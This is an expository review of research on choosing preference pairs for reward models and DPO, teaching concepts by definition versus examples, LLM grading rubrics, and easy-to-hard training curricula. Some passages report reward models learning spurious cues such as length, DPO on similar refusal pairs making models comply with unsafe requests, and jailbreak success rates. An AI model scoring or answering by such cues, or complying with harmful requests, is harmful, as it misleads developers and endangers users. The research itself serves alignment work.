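A rater who picks the better of two answers doesn't say which difference decided the choice, so a reward model may learn to score answers by a spurious attribute such as length. Developers can rarely collect a reason for every label, but they can choose which pairs raters see.

### How much one comparison can teach

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, such as accuracy and length, each multiplied by a weight. Training has to find the weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply a standard statistical result for how much one comparison contributes under the Bradley-Terry formula:

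information = p(1 − p) · ΔφΔφᵀ

Here p is the probability that raters prefer the first answer, Δφ lists the differences between the two answers' features, and the matrix ΔφΔφᵀ contains every product of two of those differences.

The factor p(1 − p) depends on the margin. If the answers are equally good, p is 0.5 and the factor is 0.25. If the margin is 3, p is about 0.95 and the factor is about 0.045. For the same differences in features, the evenly matched pair teaches more than five times as much. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

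The answers still shouldn't be as alike as possible, because that would shrink Δφ too. If they differ by d in only one feature, and that feature has a weight of 1, the margin is also d and the information is d² · p(1 − p).

| Difference d | Raters who pick the better answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

The most informative pair here is one where about 92% of raters prefer the same answer. This fits Shen and colleagues' advice to compare answers with varied features and moderate differences in reward.

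The matrix shows which weights a comparison provides information about. If two answers differ by one unit of accuracy and have the same length, the label provides information only about the weight of accuracy. If one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, the label provides information only about the sum of the two weights, so weights of 2 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 1.

A pair in which the more accurate answer is shorter gives information about the difference between the weights on accuracy and length. When raters' choices are close to even, one such pair and one in which the more accurate answer is longer together give twice as much information about each weight as two pairs that each differ in a single feature. So a balanced set of pairs that differ in both features can teach more than near-misses, which differ in only one. But developers can balance only the spurious attributes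 they know about, whereas a pair that really differs in one quality holds everything else constant, including attributes nobody has thought of.

Shen and colleagues choose each batch of pairs to maximise the determinant of the summed matrices, which is zero if any weight or combination of weights is still undetermined. In a comparison of eight selection methods on three open language models, theirs did better than choosing the pairs whose answers had the most similar scores or the most different ones. Existing reward models supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't test how well people could judge the selected pairs.

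### Random noise and biased raters

Close pairs can be informative even when raters disagree about them, though this disagreement is a common objection to using them. In the information formula, p(1 − p) is highest at a margin of 0, where each label is a coin toss. If raters split evenly between an accurate but confusing answer and a clear one with a small mistake, the split shows how much clarity they would trade for accuracy.

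The formula goes wrong when raters settle hard cases by a spurious attribute. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log odds that a rater picks an answer as

η + βΔ*

Δ* is the margin the rater would perceive after checking everything relevant, β is how strongly that margin affects their choice, and η is any bias from format, order or habit. Suppose one answer is better by 3 because the other contains a subtle error. Raters barely notice the error, so β is 0.1. They also favour longer answers, and the better answer is the shorter one, so η is −0.5. The log odds of choosing the better answer are then 0.1 × 3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and only 45% of raters pick it. Collecting more labels will make the reward model more likely to rank the worse answer higher.

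Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Raters can split evenly on either kind, but when the difference is hidden, the split is almost no evidence about quality. When the margin is small and raters pay a tenth of the attention, a developer needs about a hundred times as many labels to tell which answer is better. A developer who selects pairs because raters split evenly may end up with pairs the raters can't judge.

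Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank answers wrongly, even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. Suppose A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. The log odds of preferring the better answer are 0.1 for A over either B or C, but 0.5 for B over C, perhaps because C's fault is obvious next to B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first.

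Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. The amount expected by chance was 2.5%. Xing notes that pooling different prompts and raters could also produce this small excess.

### One quality at a time, plus ties

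Winston's program learned from near-misses what an arch must have, and from a second arch what could vary. Ordinary preference data lacks the equivalent of that second arch, because every label declares one answer better. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, supply it with a method called Crome, developed at Google DeepMind with McGill University and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. It works as follows:

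1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of those qualities, with as few other changes as possible. The original and the rewrite form a pair with a known winner.
3. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so it labels the pair a tie.
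4. It keeps the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains a new reward model on these and the original pairs.

For a tie with margin m, training minimises

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is lowest when m is 0, so training penalizes the reward model for scoring one useless answer above another because it is longer.

The ties also correct a flaw in the rewritten pairs. A language model usually lengthens an answer when making it more complete, so a pair meant to differ in only one quality also differs in length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, they still differ in length, but the longer one no longer deserves a higher score.

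Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. They compared it with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table gives the results for a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
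|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Srivastava and colleagues report gains over RRM of up to 5.4 points in average accuracy. Safety scores rose by at least six points with every model they tried, while chat scores often fell slightly. In a test that paraphrases answers or adds irrelevant text or code, a version of their reward model that reads both answers together beat RRM on 21 of the 23 types of change.

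Crome did worse with single-quality pairs alone than when the researchers added ties, whichever kind they tried. Ties teach which differences to ignore, as the same-category pairs did in the experiments by Hammer and colleagues, while single-quality pairs teach which differences matter.

A large network could still learn a narrower rule than intended, such as "ignore length when neither answer is relevant". The results with paraphrases and added text suggest that the lesson carries over at least partly to relevant answers.

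### When close pairs make training worse

The evidence on close pairs is less favourable for DPO, which uses preference pairs to train the language model itself. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs in which language models had rated both answers. They sorted the pairs into three groups by the difference in ratings and trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the difference, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges its answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo.

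After training on 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same rating, the model won fewer comparisons than before, whether the answers were both good or both bad.

This seems to contradict the information formula, in which p(1 − p) peaks when two answers are equally good, but that formula describes how well many labels together can be used to estimate a few weights. A language model has billions of weights and may see only one label for a given pair. If that label was chosen at random, the model may simply learn the random choice.

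Developers often discard close pairs for this reason. Pang and colleagues instead propose MixDPO, which trains on the pairs with DPO, starting with the widest margin and ending with the narrowest. For the last 7,387 pairs, whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, it drops the rejected answers and just trains the model to write the preferred ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won, except for MT-Bench, which is scored out of ten.

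| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO did better in most comparisons, but Llama-3-8B did worse with it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions. Ordering the pairs and switching to positive examples each helped. The rejected answers were still useful for the easier pairs, since training only on preferred answers throughout gave much worse results than DPO.

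The method's results are sensitive to the cut-off at which it switches. When Pang and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 1, Llama's length-adjusted result fell from 14.4% to 6.5%, and at 1.5 it was 3.8%. They compared these cut-offs on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark with the largest gains, so gains on a new benchmark might be smaller.

### How DPO can make the preferred answer less likely

Pang and colleagues suspect that close pairs do harm through likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the preferred answer less likely. This can happen because DPO only rewards making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model initially gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.40, the rejected answer 0.30 and all other answers combined 0.30. After training, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.03 and 0.77. The preferred answer has gone from slightly more likely than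 the rejected one to almost seven times as likely, so the model has improved by DPO's measure. But it now writes the preferred answer half as often, and usually writes an answer outside the pair.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) produced this effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never". On average over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

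Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents its current state as a vector and has another vector for each word. The better a word's vector lines up with the state, the more likely the word is. DPO pushes the state in the direction

vector of preferred word − vector of rejected word

Subtracting the rejected word's vector from the preferred word's cancels whatever the two have in common. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for plainness, with the preferred word "No" at (1, 1), the rejected word "Never" at (1, −1) and "Yes" at (−1, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, 2), which has no negation component. A small step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 2 units and that of "Yes" by 4. If these are the only three words and their vectors stay fixed, "No" starts to lose probability once "Yes" is more than twice as likely as "Never".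 Training keeps making "Never" less likely, so this may happen quickly.

The same thing happened with longer answers when Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and the researchers preferred refusals to compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so another model picked the preferred one. Training the models with DPO to prefer one refusal to another made them comply more often. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

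To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues measured similarity inside the model:

score = ⟨S₊, S₋⟩ − ‖S₊‖²

A preference pair can be scored by summing the model's internal vectors as it reads each answer and comparing the two sums. The score is higher when the sums point in more similar directions. On subsets of UltraFeedback, higher scores went with larger falls in the probability of the preferred answers during training. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict these falls. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores increased refusals. Keeping all the pairs and adding a term that trains the model to write the preferred answers also kept refusals from dropping, but raised them less.

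Later work confirms that displacement is common and that changes to the training objective can limit it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that many preferred answers lost much of their probability after one pass through the data, and that a modified objective reduced this drop. In the experiments of *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding a term that trains the model to write the preferred answers largely stopped the decline in their probability. That paper also cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for the number of tests. One reason may be that displacement is often harmless, for instance when the probability goes to a different wording of the same good answer.

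A reward model only scores text and doesn't generate it, so this drop in probability can't happen there. Pairs that differ in a single quality helped Crome's reward models, but they may therefore be riskier for DPO. Srivastava and colleagues didn't test them with DPO.

### Similar answers and equally good answers

Discussions of "hard" preference pairs often treat similar content and similar quality as the same thing. The table shows how they can come apart.

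| | Close in quality | Far apart in quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar content** | Two polite refusals with slightly different wording | A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign |
| **Different content** | Two good recipes for different dinners | A refusal and instructions for making a weapon |

The same distinction appears in the information formula, where the margin determines p(1 − p) and the difference in content determines Δφ. Two refusals with nearly the same wording teach little because Δφ is close to zero. The two recipes differ more in content, so they could teach a lot about what someone likes to eat.

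Pang and colleagues define a hard pair by its small difference in ratings, but explain the harm by the similarity of the answers. Their own data give two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, pairs with smaller rating differences tended to have answers that were less similar in meaning, as measured by a separate model. The researchers call this counterintuitive and suggest that the separate model may be at fault. Second, they used the similarity score of Razin and colleagues to filter out pairs with similar answers from UltraFeedback before training with DPO. Llama-3-8B won 9.4% of length-adjusted comparisons when trained on all the pairs, 8.1% when trained on 90% of them, and 6.2% when trained on half. If displacement from similar answers had been the main problem, removing those pairs should have helped.

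The harm may also come from arbitrary labels, which are more likely when the two answers are close in quality. The refusal experiment can't separate the two explanations, because two refusals are usually alike in both content and quality. Studies also measure similarity differently, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out in its review of work on displacement. To settle the question, someone would have to train models on all four kinds of pair in the table and use the same measures throughout.

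### Which pairs to send to raters

A language model can write a dozen answers to a prompt at little cost, but people can't compare them all. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out which pairs are worth labelling if the developer has to choose before seeing any labels. They pick the mixture of pairs, D, that minimises

tr(I · Σ_D†)

The matrix I describes how strongly each of the model's parameters affects what it writes, and Σ_D describes how much information the chosen pairs provide about each parameter. The symbol † stands for a kind of inverse, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The result is large if the pairs provide little information about parameters that strongly affect what the model writes.

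Suppose there are two parameters, one of which matters nine times as much as the other, and each pair informs about only one of them. If a share q of the pairs goes to the important parameter, the criterion is

9/q + 1/(1 − q)

An even split gives a total of 18 + 2 = 20. The best split gives the important parameter three quarters of the pairs, for a total of 12 + 4 = 16. The expected shortfall from the best possible model is roughly proportional to this total divided by the number of labels, so the even split needs about 25% more labels to reach the same shortfall. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the shortfall, and the same criterion determines both.

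Σ_D contains the differences between answers but leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so the method doesn't account for how close the answers are in quality. It does avoid pairs of near-identical answers, which provide little information about any parameter.

In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 answers to each, the method reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with Dope, an earlier method based on similar statistics. Han and colleagues then used it to select half of a pool of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 rated the answers of Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, higher after DPO on that half than after DPO on an arbitrary half. An arbitrary half is an easy baseline to beat, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test very large models. Their theory also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't allow for raters who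 overlook a hidden error.

A method for choosing pairs can take into account how hard the answers are for the rater to compare. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that needs to learn how fast a person wants it to move. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely, a simple strategy is to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can tell those speeds apart.

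Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose the question with the highest

H(answer) − E[H(answer | preferences)]

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which option the person will choose, and the second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the preferences they might have. If the person can't tell the options apart, both terms are 1 bit and the question provides no information. If the robot can't predict the choice at all but the person is certain, the question provides 1 bit.

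In two simulations with 15 people and on a real robot with 12, each person answered 15 questions chosen this way and 15 chosen by an older method that tries to rule out as many possibilities as it can. The older method can favour two identical options, because the person's indecision registers as progress under that method. People found the new questions easier, and in both simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

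Bıyık and colleagues also tried adding an "about equal" option with simulated users, and wrong answers became less common. In their model, when the threshold for noticing a difference is set to 1, 46% of people choose this option at a margin of 0 and 10% choose it at a margin of 3. A reward model could be trained on these ties from real people as well as the artificial ones that Crome creates.

They also let the robot subtract a cost from each question's value and stop when no remaining question is worth asking. One version of the cost is

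c = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

where ε is a fixed cost per question. This favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which the researchers suggest may be easier to interpret. They tested this cost only with simulated users, so they don't know whether real people judge such pairs more accurately.

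## When does a description teach better than examples?

An airline can tell its new employee that the size limit for bags is 55 cm. Teaching the same limit by example would take two perfectly chosen bags or a great many random ones. If bags also have to be soft, the word "soft" doesn't specify how soft, and it may be quicker to give the employee a few bags to squeeze.

Words like "concise" and "polite" appear many times in a large language model's training data, so a teacher may only need to name a concept the model already has. Even if each yes-or-no label rules out half the remaining candidates, it takes about ten labeled examples to identify one concept out of 1,000, while the concept's name might identify it immediately. Examples are more useful if the model lacks the concept or if its boundary for the concept differs from the teacher's.

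### Chat or demonstration

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, compared teaching by description with teaching by demonstration in an online game for pairs. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to move around a screen with 20 objects, each worth plus or minus one point, and collect the good ones. There were eight kinds of object, combining two colours, two shapes and two fills. The teacher could see the points but couldn't move. After each of the ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner said what each kind was worth.

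In the first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, the rules had three levels of difficulty. Easy rules used one feature, such as "blue objects are good". Medium rules combined two, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", and the hardest used all three. Teaching by chat worked better overall than teaching by demonstration, and the gap grew with difficulty. The study's regression implies that a chat learner's odds of valuing a kind of object correctly were about 1.2 times those of a demonstration learner for easy rules, 2.3 times for medium rules and 3.6 times for the hardest. The study also found weak evidence that people who watched demonstrations settled on simpler rules, such as "triangles are good" after seeing a teacher collect mostly triangles.

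In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, half of the teachers couldn't see colour, shape or fill, only where the good objects were. Their messages, such as "top left the top 2 are negative", were little use in the next round, when the layout had changed. Even with the easy rule, learners who got such messages scored lower than learners who watched demonstrations. Demonstrations worked about as well as before, because a teacher can play well without knowing what the learner sees.

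Three quarters of the demonstrations in that experiment earned the highest possible score. These teachers mostly just played well, unlike the people who walked in loops over coloured tiles to show that the tiles were safe. More informative demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

Descriptions also leave things out. *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier experiment with a similar game, found that many teachers using chat mentioned the most valuable objects, pink circles, right away, but took a long time to say, or never said, that triangles were worthless. Artificial agents show the same trade-off as people. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that they learned easy tasks better from demonstrations and hard tasks better from language.

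### Passing a concept between models

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Alexander Spangher and colleagues measured how well language models can pass a concept to one another. Their criteria came from people's judgements of jokes, press releases, peer reviews and other writing. The method has three steps:

1. One model reads a criterion's name and definition and labels texts as meeting it or not.
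2. A second model sees 30 of those labelled texts, but not the definition, and writes the rule that it thinks produced the labels.
3. The first model applies this rule to new texts. The researchers compare the results with the labels it gives the same texts under the original definition.

They score the match between the two sets of labels, m and m′, by their mutual information in bits:

I(m; m′) = Σ P(m, m′) · log₂ [P(m, m′) / (P(m) · P(m′))]

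Mutual information measures how much you learn about one label from knowing the other. If half the texts meet the criterion, perfect agreement gives 1 bit, 90% agreement gives 0.53, 62% gives about 0.04, and coin tosses give 0. Plain agreement would be misleading for a rare quality, because a rule that labels every text "no" would agree with most labels even though its mutual information is 0.

Prior knowledge can replace explanation. For the criterion "concise wording", a 70-billion-parameter model given only the name recovered the criterion about as well as an 8-billion-parameter model given the name and definition, or a 3-billion-parameter model given the name, definition and a longer explanation.

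Spangher and colleagues also asked whether larger models would eventually grasp every concept. They had 14 open models, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, label texts by 1,270 criteria. They scored each model by how closely its labels matched the consensus of the others, rather than in bits. For 884 criteria, the match was still improving with the most capable models. For 321, it had levelled off at a level not clearly below the match for simple rules that code can check, such as "this text contains at least one question mark". For the other 65, it had levelled off lower. GPT-5.6, a far stronger model, still fell short on all 65.

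These 65 were more often about identity and social groups, such as whether a parody captures its target's voice. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or highly on 28, so the 65 aren't simply incoherent. But the size of the group depends heavily on how the researchers measured the models' capability, and it ranged from 12 to 273 under other measures.

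### Four examples on top of a definition

Examples may convey a concept that a definition can't. Spangher and colleagues tested this on 449 criteria, the 65 that had stalled and 384 others, by adding four real texts to each definition. The texts were picked at random, two from those the model had labelled "yes" and two from those it had labelled "no".

With the definition alone, recovery averaged 0.036 bits for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.043 for Llama-70B. Adding the four examples raised recovery by about 0.006 bits on average across the two models. For labels split evenly between yes and no, that is like agreement rising from about 62% to 63%. Smaller models did slightly worse with examples than without. Llama-70B improved by more than the noise on 43 criteria and Qwen2.5-14B on 42, but only four criteria improved for both models, about as many as chance would produce. So the test didn't reveal a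 particular kind of concept that needs examples.

The researchers also tried nine other ways of choosing or writing examples, and none worked better than arbitrary examples. In one, the model wrote its own, and in another, the researchers looked for texts whose labels the definition had failed to convey. A third used pairs of very similar texts with opposite labels, the closest method here to Winston's near-misses, and raised recovery by 0.004 bits over the definition alone. This is a weak test of near-misses because the researchers measured similarity by shared runs of three characters, and two jokes can share most of their letters and still differ in several ways that matter.

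A more basic limitation is that, in most of these tests, the model had labelled the examples itself by following the definition. If it had misread the definition, its labels repeated the mistake. The examples could remind the model of its own interpretation, but couldn't correct it as a person's labels could.

The examples did correct a tendency to answer "no". With the definition alone, Llama-70B rejected every new text on 121 of the 449 criteria. Four real examples reduced this to 92, and recovery rose most on the criteria where the model had rejected everything. The examples seem to have helped the model apply the concept more than understand it.

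One of the nine tests used true labels. Models had to recognise the work of 12 humour writers, either from six pieces by the writer and six by others or from a description of the writer's voice. With the largest Llama and Qwen models, accuracy was nearly five percentage points higher with the pieces than with the description. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 7.5 points lower. Across the four models in the planned comparison, the pieces had an average advantage of 2.2 points, below the five-point threshold for success that the researchers had set in advance. Twelve writers are too few to settle which method teaches better, but with the largest models, examples seem to do better against descriptions in this test than in the others.

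### What if the learner can't put it into words?

One could object to making the second model in this method write a rule, because examples can teach things the learner can't put into words. An employee who has squeezed twenty bags may know which ones are soft enough without being able to explain how, and would fail a test that required a written rule.

Spangher and colleagues checked this by letting the second model pass on labelled examples instead of a rule. The model that labelled the new texts then saw only those examples, with no name or definition.

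| What the second model passed on | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule | 0.036 bits | 0.043 bits |
| Four examples of its choice | 0.022 bits | 0.030 bits |
| All 30 examples | 0.028 bits | 0.036 bits |
| A rule and four examples | 0.031 bits | 0.042 bits |

The rule did best for both models. The rule-writer had no information beyond the 30 examples, so comparing the rule with all 30 is fair. The models also made little use of the labels, since mixing up which of the four examples were "yes" and which were "no" worsened their results by only about 0.005 bits.

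This check answers the objection for these models and labels. But the labels originally came from a model following a written definition, so words could at least partly express the concept. Testing a concept that people recognise but can't define would require labels from people, so the check doesn't show that examples are useless for such concepts.

### When choosing examples does help

Other researchers have found that the choice of examples in a prompt can matter a great deal. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, compared random examples, examples similar to the question, and a mixture that balanced similarity against variety. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, trained small classifiers to predict whether a set of examples would lead a model to the right answer. For each new question,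 their system draws random sets until a classifier accepts one.

The table shows accuracy for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The chosen examples are the balanced mixture from Xiao and colleagues' study and the accepted sets from Wang and colleagues' study.

| Task | Study | No examples | Random examples | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning geography questions into database queries | Xiao and colleagues | not reported | 12.5% | 71.1% |
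| Answering questions about a passage | Xiao and colleagues | 42.3% | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| Maths word problems | Xiao and colleagues | 53.5% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Rating film reviews on five levels | Wang and colleagues | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.3% |
| Sorting questions into six types | Wang and colleagues | 70.5% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Sorting film reviews into good and bad | Wang and colleagues | 94.7% | 94.9% | 95.4% |

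Prior knowledge explains much of this pattern. The model can already tell a good review from a bad one, so examples add almost nothing. It can't predict how a particular dataset separates a rating of four from a five, or which six types of question the designers chose. Its prior knowledge helps even less with writing queries for the geography database, where the choice of examples matters most.

For the passages, nearly any example works. One random example raised accuracy from 42% to 69%, and three more raised it to 76%. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that the first example mainly taught the model the format.

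The examples in both studies also had correct labels or answers from the dataset, so they could give the model new information, unlike the examples in most of Spangher and colleagues' tests. Both selection methods also picked new examples for each question. A model given a query for "rivers in Texas" can adapt it for "rivers in Ohio", which helps with that question but may teach it little about the query language. A rubric usually has the same few examples for every answer, so the jump from 12.5% to 71.1% is weak evidence of how much a rubric's examples would add.

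Model size is a less convincing explanation. In Spangher and colleagues' tests, the larger models gained slightly from four random examples while the smaller ones did worse with them, the opposite of what one might expect if large models need examples less because they know more. Most of the evidence for selecting examples comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so nobody has cleanly separated the effect of size from that of prior knowledge.

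Even where examples matter, it is hard to tell in advance which will help. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) found that a single example could make a model perform better or worse than no example, depending on which one was used. The six examples with the best average record gave steadier results in different orders, but lower accuracy than random examples. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads, could predict an example's usefulness. The correlation never exceeded 0.33. Wang and colleagues had more success because they first ran the model on many questions with known answers and recorded which examples worked.

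### Rubrics for grading AI answers

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers against a written rubric or set of principles. If the grader already has the concept, a definition is a better starting point than many examples, but its wording needs testing. Spangher and colleagues had a strong model label the same texts twice, once with only a criterion's name and once with its definition as well, and 46% of the labels changed. A grader given only the word "honest" may therefore apply a different standard from one that also gets a two-sentence explanation.

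In the same study, an automatic method rewrote grading prompts to improve their performance. About three quarters of its changes mainly described what each score meant or how to report it. It also added rules for edge cases and notes on what to ignore. It almost never explained the concept itself, except when the concept was too obscure for the grader to apply without an explanation. For a familiar quality, then, a developer may gain more from describing what separates a three from a four than from writing a longer definition.

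Examples are worth adding where people and the grader disagree. A developer could have people label some borderline answers, compare their labels with the grader's, and add a few of the disputed answers to the rubric with the human label and a reason. Unlike most of the examples Spangher and colleagues tried, these would be answers the grader had got wrong. It is still unclear whether this works, since their criteria were for jokes, press releases and the like, and models supplied most of the labels. Definitions, examples and larger models did not close the gap for qualities such as parody or a community's in-jokes, so human raters are the safer choice there for now.

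A good rubric doesn't remove the need to choose examples. If training uses only the grader's scores, the model being trained has to infer the concept from scored answers, without the rubric, and can still pick up a spurious attribute such as length.

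## What should a curriculum for human feedback look like?

A curriculum is a deliberate order and mix of examples. In human feedback, the word can refer to the order in which a model trains on preference pairs, the order in which raters judge those pairs, or the preparation that raters and teachers get before they start. A developer can choose each separately. For instance, raters could judge pairs in random order, and the model could train on the same pairs from easiest to hardest.

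### Easy pairs first for the model

In 2024 Pulkit Pattnaik and colleagues applied easy-to-hard order to DPO in a method called Curri-DPO. Kumar, Smith and Yadav describe it in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026):

1. For each prompt, a person or a strong language model ranks four answers from best to worst.
2. The model first trains on the best answer against the worst, then on the best against the third, and finally on the best against the second.
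3. After each stage, the model in its current state becomes the reference model for the next stage.

The third step does more than it may seem to. DPO scores an answer by how much likelier the model is to write it than the reference model is, and the strength of each update is proportional to

σ(score of rejected answer − score of preferred answer)

If training has already put the preferred answer ahead by 3, the strength is σ(−3), or about 0.05. When the current model becomes the reference, both scores return to zero and the strength rises to 0.5. The model can then also move further from its original behaviour. Updating the reference could therefore change the results even if the pairs came in random order.

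Kumar and colleagues tested several curricula on safety training, using about 7,400 pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer. To measure difficulty, they had the untrained model answer each prompt and converted all three answers into vectors that represent their meaning. The margin is

m = cos(own answer, safe answer) − cos(own answer, unsafe answer)

where cos is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. A pair is easy if the model's own answer is already closer to the safe one. This differs from Curri-DPO's measure, the gap in quality. A refusal and instructions for making a weapon are far apart in quality, but the pair is hard by this margin if the model tends to give the instructions.

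The researchers trained three open models with their safety guardrails removed, running each method three times on each model. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, averaged over three sets of requests from outside the training data.

| Method | Order of pairs | Reference updated | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | No | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
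| Sequential | Easy to hard | No | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Random draws from a pool that gradually admits harder pairs | No | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, shuffled within each | Yes | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, with a growing pool in each | Yes | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Staged-Competence, the researchers' own method, also reduced the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers) from 37.4% to 20.9%. It lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by one to three points.

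Order alone explains only part of these large gains. The sequential method changes only the order, and it lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 23.5% to 19.3%. Staged-Competence lowered it to 9.9%. No method combined shuffled pairs with reference updates, so we can't tell from this experiment how much those updates contribute by themselves.

The growing pool also changes how often each pair appears. The share of pairs in the pool rises roughly with the square root of the time elapsed. If d is a pair's position in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the model sees it about

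2(1 − d)

times as often as in ordinary training. The easiest pairs appear twice as often, and those nine tenths of the way up only a fifth as often. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model fewer hard pairs, much as leaving out the hardest texts helped in *Beyond Random Sampling*.

Experiments on reasoning problems provide less support for ordering examples by difficulty. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained six models on arithmetic and logic problems, using both worked solutions and reinforcement learning. They compared random, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, with the same number of updates for each. No schedule was consistently better. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with one to five steps, Llama-3.2-3B solved 87% of problems with 11 or more steps whether it had trained in random or easy-to-hard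 order. The problems were artificial and the largest model had nine billion parameters, so order could still matter for other problems or larger models.

Other results are mixed. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that whether easy-first or hard-first training on mathematics worked better depended on the model and the task. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a random order matched or beat the curriculum's best results at most steps but was less stable, and at one point the model produced no working designs in 15 attempts. That comparison used only one random order. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-DPO++*, warn that when training starts with easy pairs, an image generator with a lot of capacity may overfit them, so they begin by training only some of its layers and add more as the pairs get harder.

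*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that evidence that order affects the result doesn't show which order to use. A developer who wants to try easy-to-hard training needs to compare it with training on the same pairs in shuffled order, with the same number of updates and the same reference updates. The comparison also needs to include new kinds of prompt, because Kumar and colleagues' five methods scored within about three points of one another on unseen pairs from their own dataset.

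### The order in which raters judge

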